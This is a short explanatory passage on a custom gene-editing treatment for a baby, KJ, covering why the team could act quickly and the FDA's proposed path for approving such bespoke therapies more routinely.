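This was an emergency for one child, in a year without a pandemic. The team could move quickly because it already had most of the technology it needed. It packed mRNA for the editor into lipid particles like those in the Covid-19 vaccines, and the researchers had spent years on similar editors. Companies provided materials and labor at little or no charge. KJ was also likely to die or suffer brain damage without treatment, so regulators could accept risks that would be unreasonable for a healthy person. The team needed only enough medicine for one baby, so it could skip the large trials and factories that took up most of 2020 for the vaccines.

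Making this routine is harder. In November 2025 FDA leaders described a new way to approve custom treatments, in which good results in several consecutive patients could support approval of the general method. Later patients would need a different edit but could have nearly the same delivery system, so researchers could reuse some of the safety data. So far the approach suits the liver, which lipid particles reach easily, but not the brain, which they reach poorly, or common diseases in which hundreds of genes each play a small part.
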